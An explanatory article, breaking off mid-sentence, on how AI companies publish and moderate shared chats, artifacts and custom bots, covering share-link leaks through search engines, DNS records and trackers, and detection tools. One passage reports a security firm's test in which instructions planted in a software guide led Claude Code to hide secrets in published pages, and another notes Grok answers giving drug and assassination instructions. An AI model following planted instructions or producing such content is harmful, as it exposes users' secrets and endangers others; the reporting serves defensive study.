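# Moderating shared chatbot conversations and other published AI outputs

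## How a chatbot's answer becomes a public page

By default, other users can't see what a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes in a conversation, but most of the companies behind these products also let people publish. A user can turn a conversation into a web page, put online a small program that the model wrote, share a customised version of the chatbot, or post a generated video to a public feed. The AI company usually hosts the result on its own servers, so it faces a problem that social networks and web hosts have had for decades. Strangers can read material on its site that nobody at the company checked first, and some of that material is harmful, illegal or private. Finding, judging and removing such material is usually called content moderation. Because an AI company's own model wrote much of what it moderates, the company had chances to prevent harmful output that a host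 of human writing doesn't get.

### From the chat window to the link

Users published chats before any company gave them a way to. In ChatGPT's first days, in late 2022, they shared screenshots. On 5 December 2022, the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston announced ShareGPT, a Chrome extension with a shortcut for iPhones, which turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web link. People used it more than 4,500 times within days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*.

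OpenAI released its own link-sharing feature for ChatGPT on 24 May 2023. According to the release notes in Virtualization Review's *Testing Now* (2023), a small group of testers got it first, with everyone else to follow within weeks, and anyone who received a link could read the conversation or copy it into their own account and continue it. Trend Micro, a security company, pointed out in *ChatGPT Shared Links and Information Protection* that the early feature could not limit who opened a link or count how often it was opened. Its researchers had already found personal data in shared chats, for example from people who wanted comments on a CV, and internal company material that employees had exposed. They gave no totals, so their cases don't show how common such leaks were.

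In ChatGPT as of December 2026, a job-seeker can paste in her CV, with her name, phone number and work history, and ask for improvements. The conversation is private at first. To share it, she presses Share, looks over a preview and selects "Create link". OpenAI then makes a snapshot, a fixed copy of the conversation at that moment, and gives it its own web address, called the share link. She sends the link to a friend, who opens it and reads the conversation. The page doesn't show her account name by default, but the CV in her first message still identifies her. If the friend types a follow-up question, ChatGPT starts a separate, private conversation in the friend's account.

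OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* sets out the current rules. Anyone who has a link shared from a personal account can read the page it opens. The job-seeker can't limit the link to certain readers or set an expiry date. She can share a single answer instead of the whole conversation, and anything she types after sharing stays off the page unless she selects "Update link". The link stops working when she deletes it, the conversation or her account, but any copies readers have saved remain. Locking the chat leaves the shared page public, though a user could easily suppose otherwise. Locked chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN, arrived in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*.

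A personal share link leads to an unlisted page, which needs no login and has only a hard-to-guess address to protect it.

When an employee or student shares a conversation from an account that an organisation manages, only eligible members of the same workspace can open the link. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can turn off sharing entirely, but those on the smaller Business plan have no equivalent setting. OpenAI contradicts itself on whether a workspace link includes messages added after sharing. According to its general article, the link can include them, but according to its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*, last revised about a week earlier, they stay out until the user updates the link. It is therefore safer to assume that colleagues can read anything added to a conversation after it is shared at work.

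### How the other products differ

Anthropic has replaced the open link with an email invitation as the default way to share a Claude chat, and the invitation works only for the address the user entered, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*. People on individual plans can still create an open link, but Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* advises them to "treat a public link as public". Google leaves the user's name off a shared Gemini page and lets most readers continue the chat in their own accounts. xAI (2025) warns that a search engine may index a Grok link once somebody posts it publicly, and Google did index hundreds of thousands of Grok chats, according to eWeek's *Grok AI's Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025). With Meta, the main public form is a post in a feed, which reaches people who never asked to see it.

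| Product | Who can see it | What happens to later changes | What ends access | Rules from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, shared chat | People invited by email, or anyone with a public link | Left out until the user updates the snapshot | The user turns sharing off or deletes the chat | Anthropic |
| Gemini, public link | Anyone with the link | Left out | The user deletes the link or part of the chat; otherwise six months pass (default) | Google |
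| Grok, share link | Anyone with the link | Not stated | The user removes the link | xAI |
| Meta AI, public post | Everyone, through feed, profile and search | Does not apply: the post is a single video | The user removes the post; deleting chats leaves it up | Meta |

For a moderator, expiry probably matters most here. Gemini's old pages expire automatically, but ChatGPT's personal links and Claude's public ones stay up until someone removes them, so forgotten pages accumulate unless users delete them. Smaller products vary more widely. The French company Mistral tells users in *How do I share a conversation from Le Chat* that they cannot revoke access to a shared chat. Links from the privacy-focused search company DuckDuckGo expire after 30 days, and according to *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*, the company encrypts shared chats so that even its own staff can't read them. This protects the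 person sharing, but it also means DuckDuckGo can't search those pages for harmful content and would have to wait for a complaint from someone who has the link.

Google has also changed sharing for work accounts quickly. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn on public Gemini links, which are off by default, according to Google's *Workspace admins can allow Gemini app conversation sharing for their organizations* (2026). Google's *Share chats, canvases, and generated media from the Gemini app* (2026) describes a second route, added in May and on by default, that puts snapshots of chats under the same permissions as Google Drive files. According to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*, switching off the public link feature prevents new links but leaves old ones working until someone deletes them. By contrast, when an administrator at one of Anthropic's business customers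 turns off external sharing of chats, outsiders lose access, and turning sharing back on does not restore it.

### Other ways to publish

A public artifact is a document, web page or small program that a user made with a model and that the AI company hosts for anyone to open and use, while a shared conversation is only meant to be read. Claude's artifacts are private by default. According to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, a subscriber on an individual plan can open one to anyone with the link, but visitors must sign in to a Claude account. Visitors don't need an account to open an older type, which users publish straight from a chat and which other websites can embed. The owner can withdraw an artifact, and in an organisation the workspace's owners can also cut off outside access. Anthropic, as host, can disable any artifact.

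OpenAI's counterpart, ChatGPT Sites, comes close to ordinary web hosting. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, a Site can have a database, file storage and forms, and its owner can open it to "Anyone on the internet" and use their own domain. The address of a Site on its owner's domain might not show any connection with OpenAI. Visitors can also post on a Site that has a feature such as a message board, so harmful text there may come from a visitor rather than the model or the owner. *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* makes the owner responsible for moderating what visitors add. In its *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026), OpenAI disclaims the role of publisher and reserves the right to disable any Site "at any time for any reason". The owner and the workspace's administrators can also remove a Site. Disabling public access in this way is a takedown, which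 does not necessarily delete OpenAI's own copy or anyone else's.

Custom chatbots are harder to judge from the outside because each visitor gets new answers that no moderator has seen. A custom chatbot is a standard model plus instructions and files that its maker has added, and others reach it through a store, a search engine or a link. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* sets out the options for sharing Gems, its custom chatbots, from personal accounts. They range from private to fully public, where anyone can find the Gem through Google Search and use it without signing in. Anyone with access can read the Gem's instructions and files, and anyone with editing rights can delete it. Reading the instructions helps, but somebody has to talk to the bot to learn what it produces.

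In a public feed, the company itself shows the material to strangers. Meta's feed now takes only AI-generated videos, and other users can remix them and share the results. The person who posted a video can remove it. If the post breaks Meta's rules, Meta can also remove it and restrict the account.

On the social network X, the Grok chatbot replies to people in public threads. It generates and publishes each reply in one step, with no private stage or share button. The reply belongs to Grok's account, so the person who asked can't delete it. X hosts the reply, and xAI refers people who use Grok on X to X's terms and help pages.

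Users first made chatbot answers public by posting screenshots. The site where a user posts a screenshot hosts it, and only that site or the user can take it down. The AI company has no more power to remove it than anyone else who might complain.

### Who gets hurt

Publishing a chat can harm the person who asked the questions. In June 2025 a security researcher found users' addresses and details of court cases among chats that people had made public in Meta's AI app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025). The app then had a feed of conversations called Discover, and many users seem to have thought that the Share button saved a chat privately. Sharing involved a disclaimer and a two-step process, but Android Authority still judged it misleading. Such a chat can do harm even if nothing the model wrote is wrong or forbidden, because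 other people can read it. A Claude user who has connected bank accounts faces the same risk. Under Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, attached files stay out of the snapshot, but any account figures in the messages are visible to every reader.

The page can also harm its readers through a scam, a malicious download or bad advice, and a well-known company's domain makes such a page more believable. The security firm Pluto Security, which studied Claude's artifacts in 2026, gave the examples of a fabricated internal memo, an invoice and a status page for an outage that never happened. It also tried five ways of sending data from an artifact to an outside server, and the browser blocked them all. So an artifact of the kind it tested can deceive a visitor but can't send a stolen password to an outside server. ChatGPT Sites have databases and forms by design, so a similar technical barrier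 is less likely to help. OpenAI forbids phishing on them and relies on enforcement.

People named on a shared page have the least control over it. If the page discusses a court case, for example, the opposing party didn't use the chatbot, so they never saw a preview and can't withdraw the page through the Share menu. They can report it through a button on the page or the company's form, but only if they find out that it exists.

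The fourth kind of harm comes from readers reusing what was published. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters were meant to prevent, and someone who publishes a jailbroken conversation usually publishes the method along with the result. On ChatGPT and Gemini, a reader may also be able to continue the conversation from the point where the jailbreak succeeded, though whether that still works depends on what the company has changed since. Claude's shared chats are view-only, so readers can't continue them but can still copy the text. Taking down a shared conversation does little about readers who have already learned the method from it.

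### Three chances to step in

A company can act against a harmful output at three points. The first is model-level safety, which means training the model itself, months before the conversation, to decline or avoid harmful output. The second is a generation-time filter, a separate classifier that can block a request or an answer within seconds, before the user sees the answer. The third is post-publication moderation, which means finding, restricting or removing an output that a user has already made public. It begins only after the user presses Share, which may happen at once or a year later.

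If someone asks for a fake bank login page, the model should refuse. If a jailbreak gets past it, the filter may still catch the answer. If the filter misses it too, the page can go live, leaving only moderation, and people may have opened the page by then. In the CV example, the model is right to help and the filter is right to let the answer through. The problem starts when the job-seeker presses Share or her friend forwards the link. No work on the model would have prevented this, because neither training nor filtering can account for who will read the answer later. The remaining safeguards are the design of the sharing feature and moderation after publication.

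A company could also check a page when the user publishes it. Pluto Security tested this stage on artifacts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its researchers replaced a page's contents on the way to Anthropic's server, which published the substitute without checking it. Rules against impersonation and forged records existed only as instructions to the model. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in a software guide for the model to hide passwords and similar secrets in the page. The model did so and published the result in 10 of 85 attempts (the secrets were invented for the test). Pluto sells security services and has a reason to emphasize gaps, but it also reported that the rules given to the model worked well in practice, and better with more capable models. Anthropic now does some screening at this stage. As of October 2026, according to its help page on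 artifacts, users can't invite people by email to an artifact if an uploaded file in it is awaiting a check or has failed one.

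## Designing share links that do not leak

A personal share link needs no login, so the long random string in its address works as a password. It protects the page only while outsiders don't have it.

Guessing a share link is practically impossible if it contains a long random identifier. *When AI Assistant Share Links Become Public Exposure* (2026), by the security company Varonis, explains that a share address usually consists of a fixed part followed by a random identifier. One common format, the version 4 UUID, has 128 bits, of which 122 are random, so there are 2^122, or about 5.3 × 10^36, possible identifiers. Suppose a company has a billion live share links and an attacker tries a billion addresses every second, far more than the company would be likely to let through. Each try has a probability of about 1.9 × 10^-28 of succeeding. In a year the attacker would make about 3.2 × 10^16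 tries, with about a six in a trillion chance of finding even one page, and the first hit would take about 170 billion years on average. With only 32 random bits, there are 4.3 billion possible identifiers, and an attacker who knew the rest of the address could try them all in 50 days at a thousand tries a second.

This arithmetic stops mattering once the address is recorded somewhere an outsider can look. Browsers display addresses and keep them in the history, people paste them into messages, and several kinds of internet company routinely log them. If one link in 10,000 (an invented figure) ended up on a page that search engines visit, a company with a billion links would have 100,000 exposed pages, however long its identifiers were.

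### A checkbox for search engines

Search engines find pages with crawlers, programs that visit a page and follow its links to other pages. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users open their shared chats to these crawlers. Someone who created a share link saw a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches. The box was unticked by default. At the end of July, Fast Company searched Google for ChatGPT's share addresses and found about 4,500 chats.

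OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July, even though users had to tick the box themselves. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things", according to Forbes (2025). The company also began getting the chats removed from search results. A user who wanted a friend to open the link might well have thought that "discoverable" was the setting for that. The 4,500 chats don't show how common this mistake was, though, because some people surely wanted strangers to find their conversations.

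### Grok: open to crawlers by default

xAI didn't ask. When a Grok user pressed the share button in the summer of 2025, xAI automatically published the new link on Grok's website and left it open to search engines, seemingly without the user's knowledge, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who only wanted to email a conversation to themselves could set this off. The hundreds of thousands of Grok chats that Google indexed included business details and at least one password. Files were at risk too. In a comparison with Claude a few weeks later, Forbes noted that Anthropic, unlike xAI, had kept uploaded files private when it published a chat.

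The problem dates back to at least 2023, when Google blocked transcripts from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, from appearing in search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*. By late July 2026, nearly every vendor was telling search engines to leave share pages out of their results, but Varonis could still find and open shared chats from Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek through Google.

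### How a blocked page ends up in Google

A website has two standard ways to keep a page out of search results. Robots.txt is a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they shouldn't visit. Noindex is an instruction that tells search engines not to list a particular page. The site can put it in the page's code or in a header, which is technical information the server sends with the page. If a site uses both methods on the same page, the robots.txt rule can stop the noindex instruction from working.

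Anthropic had this combination on its shared chats. On 27 July 2026, Search Engine Journal checked the site and found that robots.txt told all crawlers to keep away from the share addresses, while the pages themselves came with a header that Google treats as noindex. With that setup, a chat can get into Google as follows:

1. Someone posts a share link on a public forum. Googlebot, Google's crawler, reads the forum and notes the address.
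2. Before visiting the address, Googlebot checks the robots.txt file on Claude's site and finds that it may not open the page.
3. Googlebot doesn't request the page, so it never receives the noindex header.
4. Google knows that the address exists and has received no instruction to leave it out, so it can list the address without having read the chat.

For most pages, a bare address in the search results reveals very little, but anyone who sees the address of a shared chat can click on it and read the conversation.

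The fix is to let the crawler fetch the page so that it can read the noindex instruction, which tells it not to list the page. Google's search staff have recommended noindex for years and advise against combining it with a robots.txt block. The drawback is that the search engine has to download the private text, and the company has to trust it to leave the page out of its results. A company can still block other crawlers, since robots.txt can contain separate rules for each one. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI already use such rules to block their competitors' crawlers, according to WIRED. But Anthropic's file had no separate rule for Googlebot, so Google followed the general block. Other vendors may have had the same problem, since Varonis found that several block their share pages in robots.txt.

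Claude chats turned up in search results at least twice. After the first case, in September 2025, Anthropic told Forbes that its robots.txt file instructed crawlers not to index shared pages. Robots.txt can't reliably prevent indexing, because it only controls which pages a crawler visits. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* quotes Google as saying that publishers decide whether search engines index their pages.

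The second case began on the weekend of 25 July 2026, when Reddit users showed that a simple Google search for Claude's share addresses brought up a list of chats. At least 200 conversations appeared, and the links were also visible on Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up*. Some contained CVs with names, contact details and work histories, like the job-seeker's. Others reportedly contained the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets, which let anyone who has them take the money, according to Schneier on Security's *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026). TechCrunch found files with the names and phone numbers of primary-school children.

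Reports disagree about what Anthropic had done to prevent this. WIRED found no noindex tag on the pages it reviewed, even after they had disappeared from Google. TechSpot concluded that Anthropic had blocked indexing only after the story broke. Search Engine Journal has the best evidence, because it recorded a noindex header in the server's response and got the same header when it posed as Googlebot. WIRED could also be right, since a noindex header doesn't appear in a page's code, where someone looking for a tag would probably check. Anthropic was relying on robots.txt by September 2025 and had a noindex header in place by 27 July 2026, but nobody outside the company has established when it added the header.

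A removal request is a more likely explanation than the header for the chats' quick disappearance from Google, because robots.txt was still stopping Googlebot from reading the header. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google told Horne site owners can ask for addresses to be removed quickly from its results.

Anthropic said in its statement that it doesn't give search engines directories or sitemaps (lists of a site's pages) and that shared links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". That may well be true, and Google also thought that users could have posted the links on social media or forums. But anyone who receives a link can post it, not just the person who wrote the chat. The statement also left out the conflicting rules, which were Anthropic's responsibility.

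Anthropic now tells users that every shared chat carries a noindex instruction and that a recipient might post the link. Its help page doesn't mention robots.txt. If the old robots.txt block is still in place, Google can't read the noindex instruction.

Claude's artifacts stayed in Google's search results longer than chats did. On 27 July, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) no longer found chats but still found business plans, network diagrams and a document on how to run a clinical trial. The robots.txt rule for chats didn't cover artifacts, which have their own addresses. Users also have to withdraw artifacts separately, so someone who unshared a chat that weekend could easily have left an artifact from it online.

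### Secret identifiers in the hostname

In October 2026 the security firm Claroc reported finding more than 6,800 leaked share links from Meta's AI agent Muse, none of which had been exposed by a search engine. Their random identifiers were long enough to resist guessing, and Meta had asked crawlers to stay away. The links leaked because Meta had put the identifier in the hostname, the part of a web address that names the server, instead of in the path, which comes after it and names the page.

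Muse built each hostname from the conversation's title and the identifier. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) repeats an example that Claroc made up, in which the hostname begins with "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3" and ends with Meta's domain. To load such a page, a browser must first look up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The lookup contains the whole hostname but never the path, which normally travels to the website over an encrypted connection.

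Companies that run passive DNS services record these lookups and make them searchable, mainly so that investigators can trace phishing and other attacks. As soon as anyone opened a Muse link, even its creator, the title and secret identifier in the hostname could end up in such an archive.

TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that Claroc searched one commercial archive for Meta's domain and filtered out unrelated traffic. It could then rebuild the links from the records, and the titles often revealed the subject before anyone opened the page. The researchers looked at a few hundred pages. Most were unremarkable, but the others included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review meant for a chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses, income and mortgage amounts. Claroc didn't contact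 the people involved, so it doesn't know how widely they meant to share these pages. It found no sign that anyone had misused the links.

Claroc told Meta about the flaw on 8 October, and by 21 October Meta had paused sharing in Muse while it considered changes. Forty pages that had been open no longer loaded, but their addresses were still in the DNS records, according to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026). Meta can't recall those records, so to restore the old pages safely it will have to give them new addresses or require a login.

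Giving every page its own hostname helps to protect users of one mini-app from the code in another, because browsers generally stop code on one hostname from reading data stored by a page on another. A company can keep this protection and avoid Muse's mistake by putting a random name in the hostname and an independent secret in the path. A DNS archive would then contain only the hostname, which isn't enough to open the page.

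### What trackers learn from a chat page

Many websites load code from other companies to count visitors or measure whether an advertisement worked. These trackers usually report the page's address and title, which on a news site reveals which article someone is reading. On a chatbot's site, the title often sums up the user's question, and the address identifies the conversation.

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular chatbots. The researchers opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent while the chatbot answered. They then searched this traffic for the prompt, the title, the conversation's address and the user's details, including encoded and scrambled versions. Seventeen of the chatbots sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's address or identifier.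 Three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what a visitor saw. Seven chatbots offered a private mode, in which the researchers found no content or identity reaching outside companies.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), a larger study that included more specialised services, found the same pattern. In May 2026, the researchers examined 42 platforms, 25 of them general chatbots and 17 specialising in education, health or law. They entered set questions on each platform, some harmless and some sensitive, and checked whether the questions or the resulting conversation titles appeared in traffic to trackers. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words.

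The data often came with a name or something close to one. Thirteen of the general chatbots leaked a title or prompt, and for eight of these a single company received the user's email address as well. One legal service, AI Lawyer, sent both the title and the email address to Meta and to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Bekos and colleagues used a modified browser and found that the trackers read titles the same way they do on any other website, so the leaks did not require anyone to target chatbots.

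Both groups studied ordinary chat pages with the user logged in, and an outsider with the address of such a page usually can't open it. The figures therefore don't show how many share links leak in this way. But if a company runs the same trackers on its share pages, each tracker will probably receive a working link. The figures also date quickly, as ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question before Bekos and colleagues finished their tests.

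Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping the user's words out of page titles and removing conversation identifiers from the addresses that trackers receive. Loading no outside code on share pages would be simpler. The company would lose some information about its visitors, but the page would work just as well for readers.

### Buttons that people misunderstand

Some chats become public even when every technical safeguard works as designed. In June 2025, people posted chats, audio clips and images to Meta's Discover feed, seemingly by accident, according to Axios. The feed was public from the start, so no secret address had leaked.

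Horne wrote, in fairness to Meta, that these users had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer. If many people misunderstood the same disclaimer, the design is at least partly to blame. In most apps, a share button sends something to people the user chooses. Meta's button posted it to everyone, and the label "Post publicly" would have been harder to misunderstand.

Claude's wording caused a milder version of the problem. According to TechSpot, Anthropic correctly told users that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat, but didn't clearly warn them that search engines might list the link. Users who read that phrase will probably think of the people they plan to send the link to.

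### What each safeguard costs

No single safeguard easily deals with all of these leaks. The table shows what the main safeguards do once a link has reached someone who shouldn't have it.

| Safeguard | Search engine finds the link | DNS archive records the hostname | Tracker receives the link | Recipient forwards the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login for invited readers only | Outsiders can't open the page | Outsiders can't open the page, but can read any title in the hostname | Outsiders can't open the page | Outsiders can't open the page |
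| Expiry date | Helps once the date has passed | Helps once the date has passed | Helps once the date has passed | Helps once the date has passed |
| Noindex that crawlers can read | Major search engines don't list the page | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Neutral hostname, with the secret in the path | No effect | The record doesn't open the page | No effect | No effect |
| Preview before publishing | Limits what is on the page | Limits what is on the page | Limits what is on the page | Limits what is on the page |

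Neutral hostnames have the smallest drawback. Readers can't tell from the address what they are about to open, but the page can show a title once it loads.

Noindex is also easy for the company to add, and most users who send a link to a friend lose nothing by it. People who want strangers to find their chats lose readers. The company could give them a separate way to publish, with a label that makes the audience clear, since OpenAI's checkbox failed mainly because it sat in the same window as ordinary sharing. Even when noindex works, it only makes a page harder to find. Anyone with the address can still open it, and services that archive the web don't have to follow the instruction.

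An expiry date limits the damage from leaks that nobody has noticed. If Muse's links had expired after 30 days, most of the older addresses in Claroc's archive would no longer have worked. But expiry also affects people who still need the links. A forum answer that relies on a shared chat stops making sense when the chat disappears, and someone who wants to report a harmful answer may find the evidence gone. Companies could set a short expiry period by default and let users change it.

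A preview takes the user a few seconds to check and is most useful for catching things she forgot were in the conversation, such as a password near the top. It helps the job-seeker less, because she knows her CV is on the page and wants her friend to see it. She may not realise how widely the link could be shared, so the preview should also show who will be able to open the page.

Another approach is to share less. *InquiryBits* (Morris and Maes, 2026) describes a system that shares short summaries of people's AI conversations with colleagues, within adjustable limits. The 80 professionals in its study were broadly willing to share such summaries to help their teams work together. This might suit an office, where colleagues mostly need to know what someone is working on, but it wouldn't help anyone who needs to see exactly what the model wrote.

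Requiring invited readers to log in gives the strongest protection, because a leaked address is no longer enough to open the page. It is also the least convenient option, since the job-seeker would have to know in advance who should read the chat, and her friend would need an account. Anthropic requires readers to sign in for every chat shared from its Team and Enterprise plans.

The more serious drawback of a login is that outsiders can no longer check what the model produces. Among the Grok chats that anyone could find through Google, Fortune saw one that explained how to make a Class A drug and another that gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Both violated xAI's terms of service. The lapse that let reporters see these answers also exposed users' passwords. A login would have protected users better, but the public would have had to rely on xAI or an invited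 reader to reveal what Grok had written.

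## Finding harmful pages among the shared ones

Reporters could read Grok's drug recipe because Google had indexed the chat. xAI could find it without Google, on the servers where it stores shared chats. But there were hundreds of thousands of these chats, and one person spending two minutes on each would need about five years of full-time work to read 300,000. AI companies therefore use software to pick out pages for people to review, and also rely on investigators and complaints from readers.

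### Checks at the moment of sharing

In its transparency report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that it applies a specially trained version of its Moderation API to shared ChatGPT conversations and to GPTs, its name for custom chatbots. The Moderation API is a classifier that estimates whether text or an image falls into any of several categories of harm, such as harassment, self-harm, violence or sexual content involving minors. Outside developers can use the public version in their own products.

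OpenAI checks a GPT automatically when its maker first makes it shareable and again when the maker submits it to the GPT Store. Other classifiers look for store entries that impersonate known brands. For conversations, OpenAI can stop a user from creating a link or disable an existing one. The report doesn't specify when the classifier runs.

An early check happens before anyone has opened the page, so there are no copies to track down. But it covers only what exists at that moment. A GPT's instructions can look harmless even if its answers won't be, and a ChatGPT Site with a message board may be empty on the day it goes live. A user can also share a harmless conversation, keep chatting and press "Update link" a week later. Unless the company repeats the check then, the new messages are published unchecked.

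### Scanning pages that are already public

A later scan also lets a company use what it has learned since the pages were shared. If its staff work out in October how a popular jailbreak is worded, they can search every page shared from the spring onward for that wording.

Running the same detector twice achieves little, because a filter that missed a harmful answer when it was generated will probably miss it again when the user shares the chat. The second scan has to differ, for example by reading the whole conversation instead of one message at a time, applying a stricter standard to public material, or using a slower and more capable model. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It doesn't specify which of these the company runs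 on shared pages or how often it rechecks old ones.

Anthropic explains how it filters conversations more clearly than whether it scans published pages. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run during a conversation, each a Claude model set up to detect one kind of violation. For the parts of its service covered by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, Anthropic also has "proactive detection systems" and takes reports from users. The report's overview doesn't mention shared chats or artifacts, so it's unclear from the overview whether Anthropic checks a conversation again once it is public.

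Google's help page on shared Gemini chats and xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) both explain how to complain about a page, but neither mentions scanning. Both companies may still scan and keep quiet about it so that people don't try to get around the detectors. Any scanning xAI did missed some material. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, sexualised images and videos of famous women disappeared from Grok's website only after outsiders had asked about them. Meta's public feed would need different tools, because a text classifier could read little more than a video's caption.

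### Known images and new ones

To find images of child sexual abuse, companies rely heavily on hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file that can be used to identify it. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of images that people have confirmed as abuse. When a user uploads a picture, the company computes its hash and checks it against these databases. A match is strong evidence that the picture shows abuse, and nobody has to view the original again.

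OpenAI compares all images and videos uploaded to its consumer products with a database from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-safety technology. In a letter published by the office of US Senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI said it also filters image uploads against hashes from Take It Down, a service for people who want to stop the spread of sexual images taken of them as minors.

Hash matching can't recognise a picture that nobody has catalogued, and image generators produce new pictures, so companies use classifiers for these. If Thorn's classifier flags an upload, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a moderator reviews it. If the moderator finds it illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the US.

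Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. Known images may make up most of the reports because they are easier to catch. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Neither total is a count of harmful share pages, because both companies look for this material wherever users upload it, including in private chats, and OpenAI also reports users who only ask for it.

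Hashes help much less with text. Two conversations that contain the same drug recipe rarely have the same wording, so a company has to judge what the text means.

### Investigators

OpenAI also has people who look for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams, on particular services. An investigator could notice that one account has published thirty invoices in the names of thirty companies, while a classifier that checks one page at a time might not flag any of them.

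Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing its findings in February 2024, including an organised crime group reportedly based in Cambodia. These cases involved misuse of ChatGPT in general, so they suggest that investigators can find organised abuse but don't show how many harmful share pages they find. Tracing networks also wouldn't find someone who publishes a single dangerous conversation on their own.

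### What people share

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 142,808 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, for the addresses of share links, such as those starting with "chatgpt.com/share/". A program then opened each page in a browser and saved the conversation, and software removed names, phone numbers and other personal details. The collection covers April 2023 to October 2025 and 95 languages.

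The researchers checked the messages with two detectors, Detoxify, which is a freely available program trained on online comments, and the public version of OpenAI's Moderation API. The table shows the share of conversations in which each detector found toxic content from either the user or the chatbot.

| Platform | Conversations collected | Toxic according to Detoxify | Toxic according to OpenAI's detector |
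|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude | 946 | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| All | 142,808 | 10.6% | 9.4% |

The detectors' totals look similar, but their results differ when the chatbots' own messages are counted separately. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's messages, the highest share for any chatbot, while OpenAI's detector flagged 3.1% of Claude's messages and had Grok highest at 6.3%. A ranking of the companies could therefore change with the detector, and the Claude sample is also very small.

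Detoxify mainly looks for rude, obscene or threatening language, so a page labeled "toxic" doesn't necessarily break the rules. Yan and colleagues also set a low bar, counting a message as toxic if it scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A message that swears about a printer could exceed that score, while a politely worded phishing page probably wouldn't.

ShareChat contains only conversations that users chose to share, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and users probably leave out those that embarrass them. OpenAI's detector flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, an older collection whose users let researchers record their chats in return for free access. Self-selection may explain some of that gap, but the two collections may also have drawn different kinds of users.

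ShareChat includes only conversations whose addresses the Internet Archive had come across, so links that people only sent privately are mostly missing. If the researchers' program visited the live pages, as their description suggests, it also missed everything that users had deleted or companies had taken down. A company that removed harmful pages quickly would then look as if its users had never published any. On the other hand, people who post links in public may be especially keen to show off a jailbreak or a shocking answer. Removals would make the rate of harm in ShareChat too low and showing off would make it too high, so we can't tell whether the true rate is higher or lower.

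OpenAI runs a special version of its detector on shared conversations, yet the public version flagged about a tenth of the ChatGPT conversations that the researchers could read. The special version may be more lenient, or OpenAI may leave up many of the pages it flags. Either choice would make sense if most of the pages the public version flagged contain only swearing or a violent story.

EU law may lead to better data. From January 2027, it will give researchers a right to the publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface, according to Tech Policy Press. That data would still leave out pages OpenAI has already removed, because they aren't publicly accessible. To measure the true rate of harmful pages, a company would have to take a random sample of pages at the moment users share them and have people judge each one.

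### Why most flagged pages can be harmless

Suppose a company hosts a million shared pages, of which 0.5% break its rules. That makes 5,000 bad pages and 995,000 acceptable ones. Its detector has a recall of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of the bad pages, and a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning that it wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

The detector flags 4,500 bad pages and misses 500. It also flags 19,900 acceptable pages, because 2% of 995,000 is a large number. Of the 24,400 flagged pages, only 18% really break the rules. This share is the detector's precision, and in general:

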